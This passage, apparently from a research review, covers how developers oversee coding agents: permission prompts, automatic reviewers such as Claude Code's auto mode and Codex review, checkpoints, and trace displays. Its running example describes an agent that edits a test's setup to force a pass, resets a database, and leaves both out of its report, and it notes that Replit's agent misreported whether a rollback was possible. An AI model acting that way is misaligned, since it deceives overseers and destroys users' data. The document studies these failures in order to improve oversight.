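Written rules can also be too broad. Auto mode sets aside rules that allow any Python command, since these would let most actions bypass the classifier. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had skipped all prompts in at least one session or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, so many people who nominally had to approve every command had already opted out of some prompts.

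*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents, of which only Codex is a coding agent. The proposals often aimed for little user effort, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. None of the 21 fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

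The commercial agents mostly either prompted users often or let a model make decisions with little transparency. In the Claude chatbot, for example, Michael and Roesner chose "Needs approval" for email, but it created a draft without asking. Codex was clearer because users had to switch on automatic review themselves, but they couldn't switch it on for only some tools. Michael and Roesner tested the products in May and June 2026, so details may have changed.

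### Prompts in the login example

Three of the 24 actions in the login example caused trouble. The agent installed a package without adding it to the project's list, reset the database, and edited the test's setup so that the test passed. Suppose the database is a file in the project folder and the reset command has an obvious name.

| Design | Prompts | Package | Database reset | Edit to test setup |
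|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each edit and command | 10 | Second prompt | Fifth prompt | Ninth prompt |
| Rules that allow edits and test runs, and ask about the rest | 2 | First prompt | Second prompt | Runs |
| Sandbox without internet access | 1 | Prompt | Runs | Runs |
| Approve a plan, then let the agent work | 1 | Perhaps in the plan | Probably not in the plan | Probably not in the plan |
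| Checkpoints halfway and at the end | 2 | Visible at the end | Visible at the end, too late | Visible at the end |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Usually 0 | Classifier decides | Classifier probably blocks it | Runs |
| Codex with automatic review | Usually 0 | Reviewer decides | Runs | Runs |

A prompt only gives the developer a chance to catch the problem. The package prompt, for instance, might not show that the project's list will be out of date.

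The two automatic reviews treat the reset differently. Claude Code sends most shell commands to a classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session but allows ordinary file operations in the project folder, so it may or may not block the reset. OpenAI says Codex's automatic review doesn't run for routine actions that the sandbox already permits, so the reset would go ahead without review.

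The halfway checkpoint is useless here because the agent is still reading files after 12 actions. It would be better to pause after the second failed test, when the agent is about to reset the database. But the harness would have to detect that moment, and a failed test doesn't usually mean the agent is about to delete something.

The agent asks about the edit to the test's setup only under the first design, since that edit looks like any other. The developer can still find the edit in the diff and reverse it, unlike the reset. The set of rules in the table therefore uses the developer's attention well, because it raises one prompt for each of the two changes outside the code and leaves the edits for code review.

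Whether a prompt is worth reading depends on how often it prevents a loss. If each prompt takes ten seconds to read and re-entering the accounts takes half an hour, the developer breaks even when:

share of tasks with a prevented loss = reading time per task ÷ time saved per prevented loss

With ten prompts, this is 100 seconds ÷ 1,800 seconds, or one task in 18. With two prompts, it is one task in 90. The calculation assumes that the developer notices what is wrong, which becomes less likely as the number of prompts increases.

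### People who asked to be asked

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether rules help people make better decisions. The 113 participants did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and other everyday tasks. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were needed to do what the participant had asked. The other seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

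One group decided on every action. A second group decided only on actions that a model referred to them. The third wrote four rules in advance, choosing "allow," "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

| | Every action | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
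| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who wrote rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than those who decided on every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). Their difference from the model-review group wasn't statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

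Participants had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group. The other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of what the assistant asked to do.

Some of these approvals may have been sensible. For example, nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked the assistant to make but many people would welcome. Excluding that call, people with their own rules still approved 61% of the remaining overreach they were asked about, compared with 32% for people who decided on every action.

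People who chose "never" for a category got no prompts for it, so those who did get prompts may have been more permissive to begin with. This could inflate the approval rate, but it can't explain why the group blocked less overreach overall, because that figure includes everything the "never" rules blocked. Yan's study can't show why people approved requests so often, but they may have assumed their rules had already dealt with the dangerous ones.

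In the second group, the model referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved almost half of them. A better classifier can't help much if people approve the actions it flags without much thought.

Developers might do better than these participants, who were supervising an unfamiliar assistant and had nothing of their own to lose. Yan also added participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended, although the first, fully randomised participants showed a similar result. The study still suggests that "ask" is less cautious than it sounds, and this applies to coding agents too. It postpones the decision until the prompt appears, when the developer may be in a hurry. A developer who never wants an agent to delete a database should therefore forbid it in advance.

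Forbidding a consequence is harder than forbidding a command because it requires working out which commands have that consequence. In a separate test, Yan had a model label tools from their descriptions, then simulated "never" rules. The model failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rules should have covered. Having it ask when unsure reduced this to 11% but increased unnecessary stops from 4% to 7%.

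### Letting a second model refuse

OpenAI's automatic review replaces most of these human decisions. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate it with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox and 720 needed permission to go beyond it. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. A developer approving requests by hand would have seen 720 prompts instead of three.

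Real traffic contains few dangerous requests, so the researchers tested the reviewer on invented cases. It refused 90.3% of those in which an agent went too far by transferring data, weakening security or doing something irreversible. People may well catch fewer. According to Anthropic, internal and outside research suggests that auto mode, Claude Code's similar check, is safer than the way a typical user handles permission prompts.

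OpenAI developed and tested the reviewer itself, and reports ways to fool it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer doesn't guarantee security and can't see what an agent does inside the sandbox. A developer who keeps valuable data in the sandbox needs another safeguard, such as a backup.

### Checkpoints within a task

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied how often an agent should pause for someone to check its work. They first watched eight people supervise agents. When the final result was wrong, the participants usually went through the steps from the beginning, found the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest.

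The researchers turned this pattern into a formula for the expected time to finish a task if a person has checked everything up to step i and the next checkpoint comes after step j:

T(i, j) = C + P(no error) × R(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [D + F + redo(m to j) + R(m − 1)]

Here C is the time to check the work, D the time to find the first error, and F the time to explain the correction. The sum covers each step m where the first error could occur. R(k) is the expected time for the remaining work once everything up to step k is correct. A program starts at the end of the task and works backwards to find the schedule with the lowest expected time. It places checkpoints closer together if the agent is error-prone or steps take a long time to redo, and further apart if checking is slow.

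One test was an eight-step shopping task in which each step took the agent 20 seconds. If the first step is wrong and the person checks only at the end, the agent redoes all eight steps, which takes 160 seconds. With a checkpoint after step four, it redoes only the first four, which saves 80 seconds. If the mistake is in step eight, the extra checkpoint takes time without saving any.

In the main experiment, 48 participants from a university community supervised simulated agents in shopping, image-editing and cooking-game tasks. Checkpoints reduced the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds. They saved about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred checkpoints to a single check at the end.

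The time saved depends heavily on how often the agent makes mistakes. Six of each participant's seven tasks contained an error, and the researchers assumed that agents got 87.5% to 93% of steps right. At 87.5%, an agent completes all eight shopping steps correctly only 34% of the time (0.875⁸). At 99%, it would do so 92% of the time, and most checkpoints would interrupt correct work, so the formula would schedule fewer of them.

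None of the tasks involved programming, where checking the agent's work can take much longer than checking a shopping cart. The formula also treats every mistake as something the agent can redo, so it would count the lost test accounts as a few more seconds of work. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems could require a checkpoint before high-stakes actions, no matter how reliable the agent seems.

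### Autonomy that adjusts to the developer

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a coding agent that learns when to ask. The team had surveyed 21 software engineers. Eleven wanted an agent to check in at key milestones, and two more wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. Preferences also change with the task and as trust grows, so a fixed setting is unlikely to suit a developer for long.

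Hedwig learns in several steps:

1. The developer writes rules in ordinary language. Hedwig classifies each as either a hard constraint, such as never editing a certain folder, or guidance, such as reusing existing code where possible. It shows the developer its interpretation before saving it.
2. As they work, Hedwig records approvals, refusals, corrections and how carefully the developer reviews changes.
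3. These decisions train a small statistical model, separate from the language model, that scores each proposed action. It uses 13 features, including the size of the change, how much else it could affect, and earlier refusals of similar actions.
4. Hedwig stores the developer's corrections as short notes and adds the relevant ones to later prompts, so the agent can apply an earlier answer to a new task.
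5. When the agent proposes an action, Hedwig checks the hard constraints first and then the score.

The score is a logistic regression:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₃x₁₃))

Each x is a feature of the action, each w is the weight Hedwig gives that feature, and b is a constant. When the developer approves an action, Hedwig adjusts the weights so that similar actions score closer to 1. When the developer refuses one, it adjusts them so that similar actions score closer to 0. In the researchers' demonstration, actions above 0.90 ran silently, those between 0.20 and 0.90 ran but appeared in a summary for later inspection, and those below 0.20 required the developer's approval.

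These thresholds seem too permissive for some actions. Because Hedwig learns from approvals and refusals, the score is roughly an estimate of how likely the developer is to approve. An action with a score of 0.25 would therefore run even though the developer would probably refuse it. That may be acceptable for an edit the developer can undo, but not for a database reset. Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that Hedwig doesn't yet take reversibility into account. Until it does, the developer would need a hard constraint to protect the database.

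The evaluation had no human participants. The researchers trained Hedwig on invented decisions by a cautious developer and a permissive one, then gave it two small programming tasks with 11 write operations in total. They compared it with Claude Code, which they gave written instructions describing the same preferences. Another model judged which operations each developer would have wanted to review.

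| | Operations that needed review | Hedwig's check-ins | Claude Code's check-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious developer | 4 | 6, including all 4 needed | 2, both needed |
| Permissive developer | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Hedwig was safer for the cautious developer and more annoying for the permissive one. Each condition was run only once, so even these differences could be due to chance. The count also leaves out Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts, which could have stopped the operations it missed. The evaluation shows that Hedwig can behave differently after different histories, but not that real developers would make fewer mistakes or feel less interrupted.

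Salerno and colleagues raise another problem for systems that learn from approvals. Their interviewees sometimes clicked "allow" out of habit or haste. A system that treats these clicks as preferences would learn to check less often with developers who have stopped paying attention. Hedwig's record of how carefully developers review changes might help it distinguish such clicks from real preferences, but its researchers haven't tested this. Hedwig also lets developers withdraw trust from one kind of change without erasing everything else it has learned.

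### Showing whether an action can be undone

A prompt for the database reset might contain only the name of a command. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts also show whether and how the developer can undo the action. In the login example, a useful prompt would show that the command deletes 12 accounts from the local database and that no backup exists, which might lead even a developer who is skimming to stop.

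Their survey suggests that many developers already think about consequences in this way. In it, 98.1% of respondents were more likely to grant read-only access, 82.2% were more likely to grant a request in an isolated environment, and 69.2% were less likely to let an agent delete files. But the type of action is only a rough guide to risk, because deleting a file that version control can restore is almost harmless, while overwriting one that it can't restore could destroy a day's work.

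The harness would have to get this information from a reliable source. An agent may be wrong about what it can restore, as Replit's agent was when it said a rollback wouldn't work. The harness could instead look for a recent backup and count the records the command would delete. That is feasible for a familiar database command but harder for a script that nobody has examined. In such cases, the prompt should state that the harness couldn't determine whether the action is reversible.

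Making the action reversible would often be even better. If the harness copied the local database before every reset, it could let the agent continue and offer to restore the accounts later. For actions that people can undo, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. Neither approach works once a customer message or a password has left the company, so developers still need to approve those actions in advance or forbid them. None of these studies tested whether clearer information about reversibility improves people's decisions, but it would give them a fact that the command alone often doesn't show.

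### Separating permission from intention

Salerno and colleagues also recommend separating what an agent is allowed to do from what the developer intended it to do. In the login example, the agent had permission to edit the project's files, including the test's setup file, but the developer wanted a working login, not an easier test. In the survey, 67.3% of respondents said they were less likely to grant a request that didn't match the task, but they can make that judgement only if the harness prompts them for approval.

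One solution is to give each task a narrower scope than the whole project. A developer could let the agent edit the application's code freely but require it to ask before changing tests. In the login example, this would add one prompt, for the edit to the setup file. The prompts would be irritating in a task that was mostly writing tests, so the developer would need an easy way to change the scope for each task.

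Automatic reviewers can also compare an action with the developer's request. Anthropic designed its classifier to block actions that go beyond the request, and one of its rules covers disabling or force-passing tests that protect security features such as login. But ordinary edits in the project folder skip the classifier, so it would probably not stop the edit to the sample token. To catch such changes, the harness would have to send some permitted edits for review.

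A refusal can be ambiguous too. If the developer refuses the reset, the agent may look for another way to clear the old data, such as deleting the accounts one at a time. The agent would then be obeying the refusal but ignoring the reason for it. Salerno and colleagues therefore want to let developers rule out a whole approach. The prompt could offer one button for "not this command" and another for "don't delete any data during this task."

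## Designs that show what the agent did and why

Whatever permissions a team sets, many actions will run before anyone reviews them, so developers also need a good way to find out afterwards what happened. Most designs for this rearrange information that the action log or the code already contains. In small experiments, people answered questions about an agent's run faster and more accurately with a structured display than with an ordinary log. There is less evidence that such displays help people understand the code. For several designs, researchers have shown only that developers like them or feel more confident.

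### Displays of the agent's actions

Most tools present an agent's run as one long list of messages. Log viewers from companies such as OpenAI and LangChain add search and filters but still show a sequence of events with no higher-level structure (Hutter and Pradel, *AgentStepper*, 2026).

*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes VibeTrace, a research system that extends the open-source agent OpenCode and draws an agent's run as a graph. The system recognises 12 kinds of action, such as reading a file, running a command or starting a subagent. Each action becomes a node on a path from the request to the outcome, and the path grows as the agent works. An icon shows the kind of action, the node's size shows how long it took, and its opacity shows how much text the model processed. Failed actions are red. Hovering over a node shows the command and its output, and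 clicking on it opens the matching part of the conversation.

For the login test, this graph would clearly show the five test runs and the edits between them. The database reset would be much less noticeable, because it succeeded, so its node wouldn't be red, and took about a second, so its node would be small. The graph draws attention to slow, expensive and failed steps, which suits someone who wants to fix a stuck agent or save money. A developer worried about damage would need it to emphasise deletions and changes outside the project.

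In a controlled study, 20 people who had used coding agents answered 95% of questions about runs correctly with VibeTrace and 76% with OpenCode's own logs. They averaged 44.0 seconds per answer with VibeTrace and 99.7 seconds with the logs.

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage for a display that separates an agent's reasoning, its tool requests and their results, and adds a timeline. Eight people each examined one run in AgentGUI and another in the dashboard that comes with the agent, Hermes, with half starting on each interface. They answered 14 or 15 questions per run, such as which files the agent had produced or where the time had gone. They took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard, and answered 93% of questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard. Without one person's score of 50%, the dashboard's average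 would have been about 84%, so the gain in speed is more convincing than the gain in accuracy.

Two related tools have less evidence behind them. In *Graphectory Viewer* (2026), five people using a graph of agents' runs answered 21 of 25 questions correctly, but the sample was tiny and everyone used the graph and the other interface in the same order. Kawamoto, Higo and Kula's *Agent ATO* (2026) turns an agent's console log into a timeline. Filtered versions emphasise searches, reads, edits or commands but keep the surrounding context. Kawamoto and colleagues haven't yet tested whether the tool saves effort.

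These tests mostly measure how well people find a fact once someone has asked for it. AgentGUI's quiz even indicated where in the interface to look. A developer whose agent has emptied a database has to work out what to ask before looking for the answer. A better test of oversight would be to plant a harmful action in a run, ask people only whether anything went wrong, and count how many notice it.

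These displays only work if the session's record has been kept. One solution is to store each session with the project's code, as the developers in SWE-chat did. A colleague investigating the early logouts six months later could then find the original instruction, the error messages the agent was reacting to and the edit to the sample token. But the log also contains the contents of files the agent read, which may include passwords that the team would have to remove before sharing it. The log would also be long, so the colleague would probably want one of the displays above to read it.

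### How much to show

To notice something in a display, a developer needs the display to include it and has to read that part:

chance of noticing = chance that the display includes it × chance that the developer reads that part

Suppose the full log always includes a database reset, but developers read far enough to see it only 20% of the time. Suppose also that a short summary mentions the reset half the time, and developers read the summary 80% of the time. They would notice the reset in 20% of cases with the log and 40% with the summary. If the summary mentioned the reset less than a quarter of the time, developers would notice it more often with the log.

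These numbers are invented, but both problems occur in practice. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) used two runs whose logs contained 6,368 and 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, the shorter log would take about 27 minutes to read. A summary can be incomplete, like the final report in the login example, which leaves out the reset.

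AgentStepper, a debugger for people who build coding agents, tries to offer both summaries and full detail. A model condenses each message into one sentence, with instructions to ignore repeated text and describe what has changed since the previous message. The user can open the full message behind any sentence, and can see the agent's code changes at each point in the run.

Hutter and Pradel gave 12 people one task that tested how well they understood a run and two that involved finding bugs in an agent's own program. Those with AgentStepper scored 67% on the first task, barely more than the 64% scored by those with raw logs. On the bug tasks, those with AgentStepper succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 17% for those with raw logs, and rated their frustration at 2.4 out of 7, compared with 5.4. The summaries may have contributed little to the improvement on the bug tasks, because AgentStepper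 also lets people pause an agent and step through its run. The results still show that a tool can make people far less frustrated without helping them understand a run much better.

Like the agent's own report, a model's summary can be wrong. Yan and colleagues interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents and found that they doubted agents' summaries and preferred displays based on actions they could check. An ordinary program can shorten a log without this risk by counting actions of the same kind. It would reduce the login example to 14 reads, three edits, five test runs, one installation and one reset. The developer still wouldn't know what the reset deleted, but they would know that it happened, and a five-line summary is short enough to read every time.

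### Finding out why

A developer who clicks on an action in VibeTrace can read what the agent wrote around that point. This is quicker than searching for the reason, but the stated reason may not be the real one. The order of events can also help explain an action. In the login example, the agent reset the database just after an error about old time formats, which suggests a connection without proving it.

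A user can test a suspected cause by going back, changing it and letting the agent continue. AGDebugger, which Epperson and colleagues built for teams of agents, supports this by saving the state of every agent before each message. The user can return to an earlier message, edit it and run the rest again. The original run stays on the screen in a separate column, so the user can see where the two runs diverge.

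The researchers tested it on questions that required web research, not on programming. One question was how many at-bats a certain Yankees player had in 1977. The agents failed partly because they misread a table and tended to give the figures for a more famous player.

In the first part of the study, six people each diagnosed two failed runs, one with AGDebugger and one with a version that couldn't rerun anything. They described the errors equally well with both. They spent about 10 of the 15 minutes reading before they edited a message, so they had little time to benefit from reruns. In the second part, eight other people received a list of the known errors and had 30 minutes to steer one run to the right answer. Only two succeeded, though on average the group rated the ability to go back 4.9 out of 5. Several said that trying out changes had taught them how the agents behaved. The study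 shows that people value reruns, but not that reruns improve their diagnoses.

In the login example, a developer could go back to just before the agent edited the test's setup and add an instruction that the sample token must last an hour. The agent might then find the remaining error in the token code. That would be useful even if the developer never learned why the agent had changed the sample token.

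Finding out why the agent edited the setup file would take more than one rerun, because a model given the same input can act differently each time. Suppose the developer thinks a line in the project instructions prompted the edit, removes that line and reruns the agent. If the agent would have left the file alone half the time anyway, one rerun without the edit is only weak evidence that the line was the cause. Five reruns in a row without the edit would be much stronger evidence, since that would happen by chance only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵).

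Reruns also depend on how much of the earlier state the tool can restore. AGDebugger can return a browsing agent to the right web page but can't restore everything happening there, so the restored state is only approximate. A coding agent sent back to the step before a database reset would still find the database empty, unless the saved state included a copy of it.

VibeTrace also lets a developer branch off from an earlier action, and turns successful corrections into written advice for later tasks. Yan and colleagues tested the advice with a simulated developer. Whenever the agent failed a benchmark task, a program sent it back with the same general hint to look for the root cause more carefully. With the resulting advice, the agent succeeded in 68 of 100 attempts at new tasks (20 tasks, five attempts each), compared with 65 without it. The test didn't measure how well real developers would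 choose where to step in.

Developers can also check the result against their request without knowing the agent's reasons. AgentGUI has a second model that divides the request into criteria, looks for evidence of each in the files and the log, and writes a report. Zhao and colleagues gave small models a job that required producing 15 files. After one such audit and a chance to correct the work, one model's completion rate rose from 44% to 78%, and the largest model's rose from 92% to 98%. The audit ran only after a program had found the work incomplete, so the test couldn't measure how often the auditor would object to finished work. The auditor would also have trouble with side effects, because criteria based on "Fix the failing login test" would probably not include keeping the test accounts.

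### Diagrams of the project

A developer may know every action the agent took and still need help understanding the code. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) puts a diagram of the project next to the chat. A model reads all the project's files and divides the program into at most eight modules by function, such as detecting duplicate payments or tracking a budget. Arrows with labels like "feeds into" show how the modules affect each other. A module blinks while the agent is working on its files and stays highlighted afterwards if the agent changed it. The developer can open a module for more detail or ask the agent to change it.

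The diagram can also serve as a short walkthrough. In the researchers' example, a developer asks why an expense tracker treats two payments on the same day as one. The interface identifies the responsible module and numbers three places in the diagram for the developer to read in order.

To test the design, the researchers randomly assigned 16 developers to work with or without the diagram. Both groups had the same agent and chat. The developers added features to a program that converts text into web pages, in three 15-minute tasks that built on each other. All 48 attempts passed their tests. The developers then answered questions about the project. They could still read their interface but could not get help from the agent.

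| Measure (group medians) | With diagram | Chat only | Cliff's δ (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the features they had built, out of 16 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.03 (−0.49 to 0.53) |
| Questions about how parts relate, out of 18 | 7.5 | 4.0 | 0.45 (−0.15 to 0.81) |
| Questions about exact places in the code, out of 5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | −0.45 (−0.80 to 0.12) |
| Extra minutes on the later tasks compared with the first | 0.4 | 4.5 | −0.80 (−0.95 to −0.37) |

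Cliff's δ compares every person in one group with every person in the other:

δ = (pairs in which the diagram user has the higher value − pairs in which the chat user does) / all pairs

With eight people in each group, there are 64 pairs, so a δ of 0.03 means diagram users won only two more pairs than they lost.

The diagram made no visible difference on the main measure. Both groups understood rather little, scoring about a third of the points, even though all their code worked. Diagram users may have understood relationships better and locations worse, although both intervals include zero. Such a pattern would make sense, because the diagram shows relationships and leaves out most locations. Participants could also consult the diagram during the test, so a higher score wouldn't necessarily mean that they had learned more.

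The clearest result is that chat users slowed down as the project grew, while diagram users hardly did. The researchers had not planned this comparison and made many others, so they treat the result as something to test again.

The diagram didn't ensure that people checked the agent's work. After 19 updates that named the modules the agent had changed, participants looked into one of those modules nine times. All eight participants admitted accepting some changes without really checking them. They also trusted the agent slightly less than the chat users did, with a median of 17 out of 20 compared with 18. Their lower trust may have been better calibrated, but the study can't show whether it was.

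*Rasoi* (Sahni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses diagrams to show what changed between two versions of a project. It draws the project at several levels, from the whole system and the outside services it uses down to individual components, and colours whatever the agent added, modified or removed. Twelve people, most of them doctoral students, used it for a week on their own projects.

The diagram helped some developers notice things they hadn't thought to look for. One had asked an agent to make an Android app more robust. The diagram showed that the agent had removed something, which turned out to be a sound that warned users. Another had asked an agent to split a large program into modules and saw no new modules in the diagram. The developer became suspicious before running the code, which was indeed broken. An ordinary diff would have contained the same information, but spread over many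 lines.

Ten of the 12 participants said Rasoi made them more confident in their own understanding, and only two said it made them trust the agent more. Sahni and colleagues consider this the better outcome, since the aim is for developers to judge the changes themselves. But they didn't test anyone's understanding or include a comparison group, and people can become more confident without understanding more.

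Eight participants also found Rasoi most useful at particular moments, such as after a large change. When they asked for more detail, they wanted detail that answered their current question. For example, one who was moving a project from one database service to another needed to know which functions still used the old one, and a fuller diagram of everything would not have helped much. This suggests that a product should show its most detailed view only when the developer is reviewing changes, and let them say what they want to check.

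Diagrams involve the same trade-off as summaries. Rasoi shows only the main modules and explicit connections, and Vibe-GUIDE compresses a large project into eight modules, the same number it uses for a small one. A missing arrow could make a developer think a change is safe when it isn't. Vibe-GUIDE may also divide the same project differently the next time someone opens it, and Chou and colleagues haven't measured how much its diagrams vary.

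### Explanations and the order in which code appears

The best result for tested understanding of code comes from Ivie, a simpler tool that places short generated explanations beside new code, both for whole blocks and for single expressions. According to *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025), programmers using Ivie answered 90.2% of comprehension questions correctly, compared with 65.0% for those using a chatbot in the editor. One likely reason is that Ivie users didn't have to decide what to ask. However, the explanations covered code that a model had just generated, and developers could easily start skipping them if they appeared beside every edit in a long agent session.

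Another design changes the order in which code appears. Chat assistants often display code character by character, because that is how the model produces it. Su, Brasser and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Structure*, tried showing the outline first. For a loop, the reader sees the empty frame, then the starting value, the stopping condition and the step, and finally the instructions inside.

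Researchers tracked the eyes of 53 people reading three short Java programs, one shown all at once, one character by character and one outline first. Participants looked at fewer places for longer when the code appeared gradually, and this effect was stronger with the outline first. Many said the outline-first version helped them see the structure. Their quiz scores with it were almost the same as with the character-by-character version, at 4.36 versus 4.43 for memory and 5.00 versus 4.93 for comprehension. The researchers think the quizzes were too easy to reveal a difference. The study shows that the way code is displayed changes how people read and what they prefer. These findings are less relevant to agents, which have often finished several edits before the developer opens a file.

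An explanation gate requires the developer to explain a change before continuing, whereas all the designs above can be ignored. In the login example, the question could be what happens to a user who has been logged in for seven and a half hours. A developer who couldn't answer would have a reason to read the token code. Specific questions like this should work better than "Do you understand this change?", which people can answer by habit. But a gate on every small edit would soon be as annoying as a permission prompt, so a team would do better to reserve it for code that it expects to maintain. The gate's value for people working with agents still needs testing.

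### Simpler code and less copying

Balepur and colleagues suggest changing both the prompts developers write and the output agents give them. In their experiment, nearly four in five of the prompts students gave the agent simply copied the task's requirements. The 25 students who did this at least once averaged 65% on the comprehension quiz. The nine who at least once described the code they wanted, for example by naming the page element a message should go in, averaged 74%, although both groups had scored about the same on the earlier test of web programming.

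The researchers therefore propose that an agent could recognise a copied request and encourage the user to review the code and rewrite the prompt in technical terms. The evidence for this is weak, because the groups overlapped and students who already understood the code were better able to write technical prompts. Copying can also be sensible, since a developer who rephrases a colleague's precise specification may only introduce mistakes.

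They also propose training agents to write more readable code. Students whose main program file had fewer lines and a smaller share of comments understood their code better. Shorter code may be easier to understand, or students who understood their code may have kept it short. Some students found comments helpful for working out where to add a feature, so fewer comments can't always be better. A model rewarded for low line counts might squeeze several steps into one line. Rewarding code that people judge to be readable would be safer but more expensive.

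One objection is that users want speed. Even the students who had used the restricted chatbot rated their preference for using an agent next time at 3.9 out of 5, compared with 2.7 for the chatbot. One asked why they should learn all this when the AI could build it. A company that made its agent refuse lazy prompts could lose customers to a company whose agent accepted them.

This objection applies more to refusing prompts than to writing readable code, which takes no extra effort from the user. The students were comparing the agent with a chatbot that left most of the programming to them, so we can't conclude that they would reject a simpler diff or a short explanation. They gave an even higher rating, 4.1, to being able to switch between the two tools. Developers may accept slower work on the parts they need to understand if they can choose those parts.

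### Testing agents together with people

Companies have little reason to make agents easier to understand if nobody measures it. The position paper *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers concentrate too much on whether an agent can finish a task alone. On a widely used set of real bug reports, for instance, agents' fixes are consistently longer than the reference fixes written by people. Longer fixes take more work to check, but a test that records only success or failure doesn't capture this.

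They propose measuring how well people and agents work together, including two qualities that matter for oversight. Steerability is how closely an agent follows a correction made partway through a task. To measure it, a researcher would compare what the agent does after the correction with what the person meant it to do. Verifiability is how well people can judge the agent's output:

verifiability = average agreement between a person's verdict and the correct verdict

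This is the right question, but the share of verdicts that developers get right would be a poor measure. If 95 of an agent's 100 changes are correct, a developer who accepts them all without reading them scores 95%, and would score even higher with a better agent. Researchers should therefore report separately how many faulty changes developers catch and how many good ones they reject.

Wang and colleagues argue that collaboration with AI is worth studying even if AI takes over programming, because people will still have to decide what they want and judge whether they got it. They suggest using simulated users and data from everyday use to address the objection that studies with people cost too much. They also reject leaving collaboration to product designers until models are more capable, because they think training models to work alone won't produce good collaborators. Their example is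 ChatGPT, which became useful as a conversation partner because its makers included people's preferences in training.

The reply about cost is only partly convincing. Simulation works well for testing steerability, because a simulated user can give an agent the same correction a thousand times and check whether it obeys. It is much less suitable for testing whether people understand a display. A model can read a 7,000-word log without getting tired, and the authors note that simulated users are too alike and too cooperative. Researchers still need to test the display with developers.

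Those studies also need tasks that require participants to understand the program. In the Vibe-GUIDE experiment, participants in both groups pasted the instructions into the agent and could see from visible tests when the work was done. They could finish without knowing how the program worked, so the diagram had little chance to help. Chou and colleagues say they would first change the tasks so that nobody could complete one by giving it to the agent in a single message.

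## How understanding affects adoption

Adoption can mean using agents at all, letting them act without asking permission, or shipping what they produce. In the login example, the developer does the first by asking an agent to fix the test, the second by turning off permission prompts, and the third by merging the new token code. Poor understanding could discourage one of these without affecting the others.

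Prashanth Chandrasekar, who runs the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, argues in McKinsey's *Building trust to scale AI* that adoption has moved faster than confidence and that this gap "is shaping how quickly AI can scale." The argument is about trust, which can fall as understanding grows, for example when a developer learns how often an agent makes mistakes. Stack Overflow sells verified technical knowledge to companies that use AI, so it benefits if they see trust as the obstacle to scaling AI.

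### Using agents at all

In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025*, 31% of respondents used AI agents at work. In a smaller survey of 1,100 people in April 2026, described in Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 59% did. Daily use rose from 14% to 37%.

JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports much higher use. Of more than 15,000 professional developers surveyed between May and July 2026, 90% used coding agents at least weekly. JetBrains sells such tools, but it weighted the answers to represent developers worldwide. Growth over a month or two can't explain a gap this large. Job titles don't explain it either, since only 59% of the full-stack developers in Stack Overflow's sample used agents. The surveys probably reached different people and used "agent" to mean different things.

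Developers' trust in AI tools didn't rise with use, at least until 2025. Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) reports that the share of developers using AI tools of any kind rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025. Chandrasekar says trust in the output fell from about 40% to about 30% in the last year of that period. The 2025 survey page reports that 33% of developers trusted the accuracy of AI tools and 46% distrusted it.

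Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* seems to show a dramatic reversal, with 87% of respondents having some trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year." But the question had changed. In 2025, people rated their trust on a scale from high trust to high distrust. In 2026, they chose the circumstances in which they trusted AI:

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
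| I trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

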